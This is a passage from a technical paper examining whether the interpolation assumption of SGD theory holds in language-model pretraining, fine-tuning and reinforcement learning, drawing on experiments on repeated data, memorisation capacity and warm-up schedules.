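In the worst case, according to the accompanying theory, halving the gradient norm that SGD is guaranteed to reach takes 4 times as many sample gradients under strong growth, 16 times as many under noise of bounded variance, and about 45 times as many under the noise described above with a = 1.49. The remedy is to increase the batch size with distance from the starting point. In pretraining runs on models with up to one billion parameters, this schedule reached a lower validation loss than either small or large fixed batches with the same number of tokens. It took fewer than a tenth as many steps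 as the small batches.

The practical result supports using larger batches later in training, but the noise was measured at random displacements from an untrained model, which does not test interpolation. The loss probably rises along these displacements, and the weak growth condition would then allow the noise to rise too. Tran and colleagues came closer to a direct test by following actual training, where they found that GPT-2's full gradient hardly shrank.

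### Many passes over a small corpus

Training comes closer to interpolation when the corpus is small enough for the model to store and the model sees it many times. Kim and colleagues simulated a shortage of data by training models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, more passes always lowered the training loss, but the validation loss eventually rose. When they trained every model for four passes, the larger models had lower training losses but higher validation losses.

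Their best recipe deliberately kept the models from fitting the data perfectly. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest, compared with the usual 0.1. With strong decay, both losses fell slowly at first and then dropped quickly near the end, when the step size approached zero, as is typical of training with substantial gradient noise.

In the Korean runs, the text would fill only a small part of each model's capacity. The 134-million-parameter model's validation loss reached its minimum of 4.97 nats after about five passes through the text and rose to 7.80 after 32, so the typical probability of the correct token in new text fell by a factor of about 17. The larger model's loss rose from 4.89 to 7.61. Replacing some of the tokens at random, a form of data augmentation, reduced the final loss to 6.42 for the smaller model and 6.87 for the larger. This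 steep rise is a strong sign of memorisation, but we cannot tell from the validation loss how close the training loss came to zero.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured when repetition stops helping by comparing models that saw the same text several times with models that saw only new text. At every training budget, a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. If the models had memorised the text in one pass, a second pass would have helped little.

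The value of later passes depended on how much text there was for each parameter:

| Training tokens per parameter, repeats included | Passes | Different tokens per parameter | Value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 | about 0.9 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.6 | zero or below |
| 300 | 8 | 37.5 | about 0.65 |

At 3.6 bits per parameter and about 3.7 bits per token, a model can store roughly one token per parameter. In the table, repeating the data stops helping entirely only in the row with less than one token per parameter. Two very different experiments therefore roughly agree, which makes it plausible that repeated training becomes harmful once the model can memorise its text. The match is only rough because a token's unpredictable content depends on the model and the corpus.

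In Chai and Xiong's runs on a fixed corpus, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with two billion. The larger model can store more of the text and starts to overfit sooner. Repeating each part of the corpus several times in a row, instead of spreading the repeats over the whole run, raised the held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

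### Memorised subsets

A language model can memorise some documents during pretraining while remaining far from fitting most of its training text. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a tenth of the training tokens came from a repeated pool of documents, mixed at random with new text. The number of tokens from the pool was fixed, so more repeats meant a smaller pool. For every model size, the loss on held-out text was highest at an intermediate number of repeats.

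Storage capacity offers a possible explanation. In a run like that of the 610-million-parameter model, the repeated tenth would be 1.2 billion tokens. With two repeats, the pool has 610 million different tokens, enough to fill the model's capacity, but each appears too rarely for the model to memorise it. With 1,000 repeats, the pool has 1.2 million tokens and takes up about 0.2% of the capacity. Between these extremes, a pool can be large enough to use much of the capacity and repeated often enough for the model to memorise it.

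A run that memorises its repeated documents meets the interpolation condition on part of its data. Gradients from the memorised documents nearly vanish, while those from new documents do not. If the repeated documents made up a tenth of the data and their loss fell to zero, while the loss on the rest stayed at 2.56 nats, the average training loss would still be about 2.3 nats. The average therefore doesn't show that some documents are memorised, or how far the model is from fitting the others.

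### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on a fixed file of prompts with good answers, often for several passes. These files are small by comparison. Ten thousand answers of 500 tokens each contain five million tokens, which take 18.5 million bits to store at 3.7 bits per token. That is less than 1% of the capacity of a model with 610 million parameters. A pretrained model can also predict much of an answer without storing it.

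Some methods train only a small set of added weights and leave the others unchanged. If the added weights make up 1% of the model, they can store about 22 million bits at the same rate, which would be barely enough to hold the answers. Whether an exact fit is possible can therefore depend on the method.

A language model can fit its training data almost perfectly even when the data contain conflicting answers. If the same prompt appears with two different answers, the loss averages at least 0.69 nats per answer, as it does per image for two identical images with different labels. For answers of 500 tokens, that is 0.0014 nats per token. However, the loss is concentrated on the few tokens where the answers diverge, and the sample gradients there stay large.

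Whether fine-tuning fits its training data depends on how long it lasts. Three passes through 10,000 examples in batches of 16 take only 1,875 steps, and most recipes use small step sizes to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. Such a short run probably ends well above zero loss, while dozens of passes with little regularisation should come close to it. The interpolation condition is therefore most plausible in the fine-tuning stage of language-model training, but claiming it in any given case still requires evidence of a low training loss on the fine-tuning data.

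### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a reward function scores them, and the update raises the probability of the answers that scored above a baseline and lowers that of the others. The training examples therefore depend on the current weights w, so there is no fixed list of sample losses f_1, …, f_n that a single w could minimise simultaneously.

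The updates can still shrink. Suppose that a model answers one prompt correctly with probability p, where p is the logistic function of a single score. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the baseline is the average reward, p. The update to the score is then (1 − p)² after a correct answer and p² after a wrong one. As p approaches 1, almost all updates go to zero, but each rare wrong answer produces an update close to 1.

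At p = 0.99, the average squared update is about 98 times the square of the average update, and this ratio grows without limit as p approaches 1, so the strong growth condition fails. The average squared update still goes to zero in proportion to the remaining error 1 − p, as in the weak growth condition. It vanishes only because the task's correct answer is certain and the reward for a given answer does not vary at random.

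Some methods train on a fixed dataset of answers that people or models have ranked. These methods have fixed sample losses, and the questions about supervised fine-tuning apply to them too.

### Theories that keep the assumption

Some theoretical work on language models assumes interpolation all the same. A clear example is Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, which explains why training works better if the step size starts small and increases. They assume that the curvature of the loss is at most

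H_0 + H_1 · (f(w) − f*)

for constants H_0 and H_1. At the start the loss is high, so the curvature may be high too and only small steps are safe. As the loss falls, the safe step size rises. Their rule for full gradient descent is the step size 1/(10H_0 + 20H_1(f(w) − f*)), and they prove that it converges faster than any constant step when the initial loss is large.

This part of the theory does not need interpolation. They assume it when they extend the result to mini-batches, requiring the minimum of every sample loss to equal the minimum of the full loss. They call this assumption "typically satisfied for over-parameterized networks" and cite Ma and colleagues. They then trained models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, using close to the amount of data that makes the best use of computation, about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio,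 the models have far too little capacity to interpolate the data.

The mini-batch theorem also gives little information about a single pass through the data. It bounds the average over all steps of the smaller of the excess loss and H_0/(2nH_1), where n is the number of training examples. The bound is informative only once it falls below H_0/(2nH_1), which takes more than 40n · H_1 · d²/θ² steps, where d is the distance from the start to the nearest minimiser and θ is the constant of the aiming condition.

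For the rule to start at a third of its final step size or less, H_1 times the initial excess loss must be at least H_0. The curvature condition limits how fast the loss can rise with distance from a minimiser, so H_1 · d² must be at least 1.73. With θ = 1, the theorem then requires more than 69 steps per training example, which is over 1,000 passes through the data with batches of 16.

Alimisis and colleagues defend their assumptions about the shape of the loss by arguing that the aiming condition and the PL inequality both hold at least near the starting point, and warm-up concerns the start of training. But the theorems behind this argument cover networks so wide that an exact fit to the data lies close to the random starting weights, so they don't apply to a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which has no exact fit.

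An approximate version of the defence does better. Early in training the loss is so high that the loss gap matters little. The earlier bound on the squared sample gradients is proportional to the average excess of the sample losses over their own minima. For documents whose own minimum is zero, that excess is simply f(w). Under interpolation with the same minimum f* of the full loss, it would be f(w) − f*. If f* is 2.56 nats, the two compare as follows:

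| Training loss in nats | Excess under interpolation | Actual excess | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.8, the loss of a uniform guess among 50,000 tokens | 8.2 | 10.8 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.4 | 6 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 3 | 6.9 |
| 2.6 | 0.04 | 2.6 | 70 |

These figures are upper limits on the gradients, not measurements. They suggest that a theory based on interpolation is only slightly wrong about the noise at the very start of training but badly wrong near the end. In experiments by Alimisis and colleagues, warm-up ended when the batch loss fell below a threshold that they tuned between 3.5 and 4.5 nats. By then, the allowance for noise is already two to four times as large as interpolation would imply.

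A second defence is that the theory predicts what happens in practice. Alimisis and colleagues found that a stand-in for the curvature fell roughly linearly with the loss over much of early training, a phase that accounted for about 20% of the total reduction in the loss. Until the loss reaches a threshold, their schedule divides the step size by the ratio of the batch loss to that threshold. It matched a tuned linear warm-up for all three model sizes, and both beat training without warm-up. These results support the link between curvature and loss but not interpolation, because the schedule never uses the minimum loss of a batch. Polyak steps do use it, which is why the distillation experiment used a teacher's loss instead of zero.

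Other theorists assume a small amount of noise at the minimum instead of exact interpolation. For strongly convex losses, constant-step SGD then converges only to a noise floor, as in *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science* (2026). Galli and colleagues extend their high-probability bounds for convex losses to this case. After k steps, the error has one part of order 1/k, as under interpolation, and another of order σ/√k, where σ measures the noise at the minimum. Doubling σ makes the noise part the larger one after a quarter as many steps. These results suit a classifier or a fine-tuned model that almost fits its data. They give little reason to treat pretraining as nearly interpolating, since the remaining loss of 2.5 nats is large compared with the 8 nats that training removes.

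Theory for pretraining can also avoid assuming interpolation. In *On the Role of Batch Size in Stochastic Conditional Gradient Methods*, Islamov, Machacek and colleagues (2026) assume only that gradient variance is bounded and that the gradient norm is at least proportional to the excess loss. Islamov and Lucchi, two of the three researchers behind the warm-up theory, are also co-authors of this paper. In a 124-million-parameter model trained on 2.7 billion FineWeb tokens, the measured variance fell roughly as 1/m with batch size m. This is a weak test of the variance assumption, because averaging independent samples has the same effect with or without interpolation.

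The theory predicts that the best number of tokens per batch grows as the two-thirds power of the total number of training tokens. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.47 with Adam, but the theory covers a different family of optimisers. Doubling the data would raise the best batch size by 59% according to the theory and by 39% according to the measurements. The theory overestimates the growth but correctly predicts that the batch size increases, whereas the convex interpolation formula gives a critical batch size that does not grow with the length of training.
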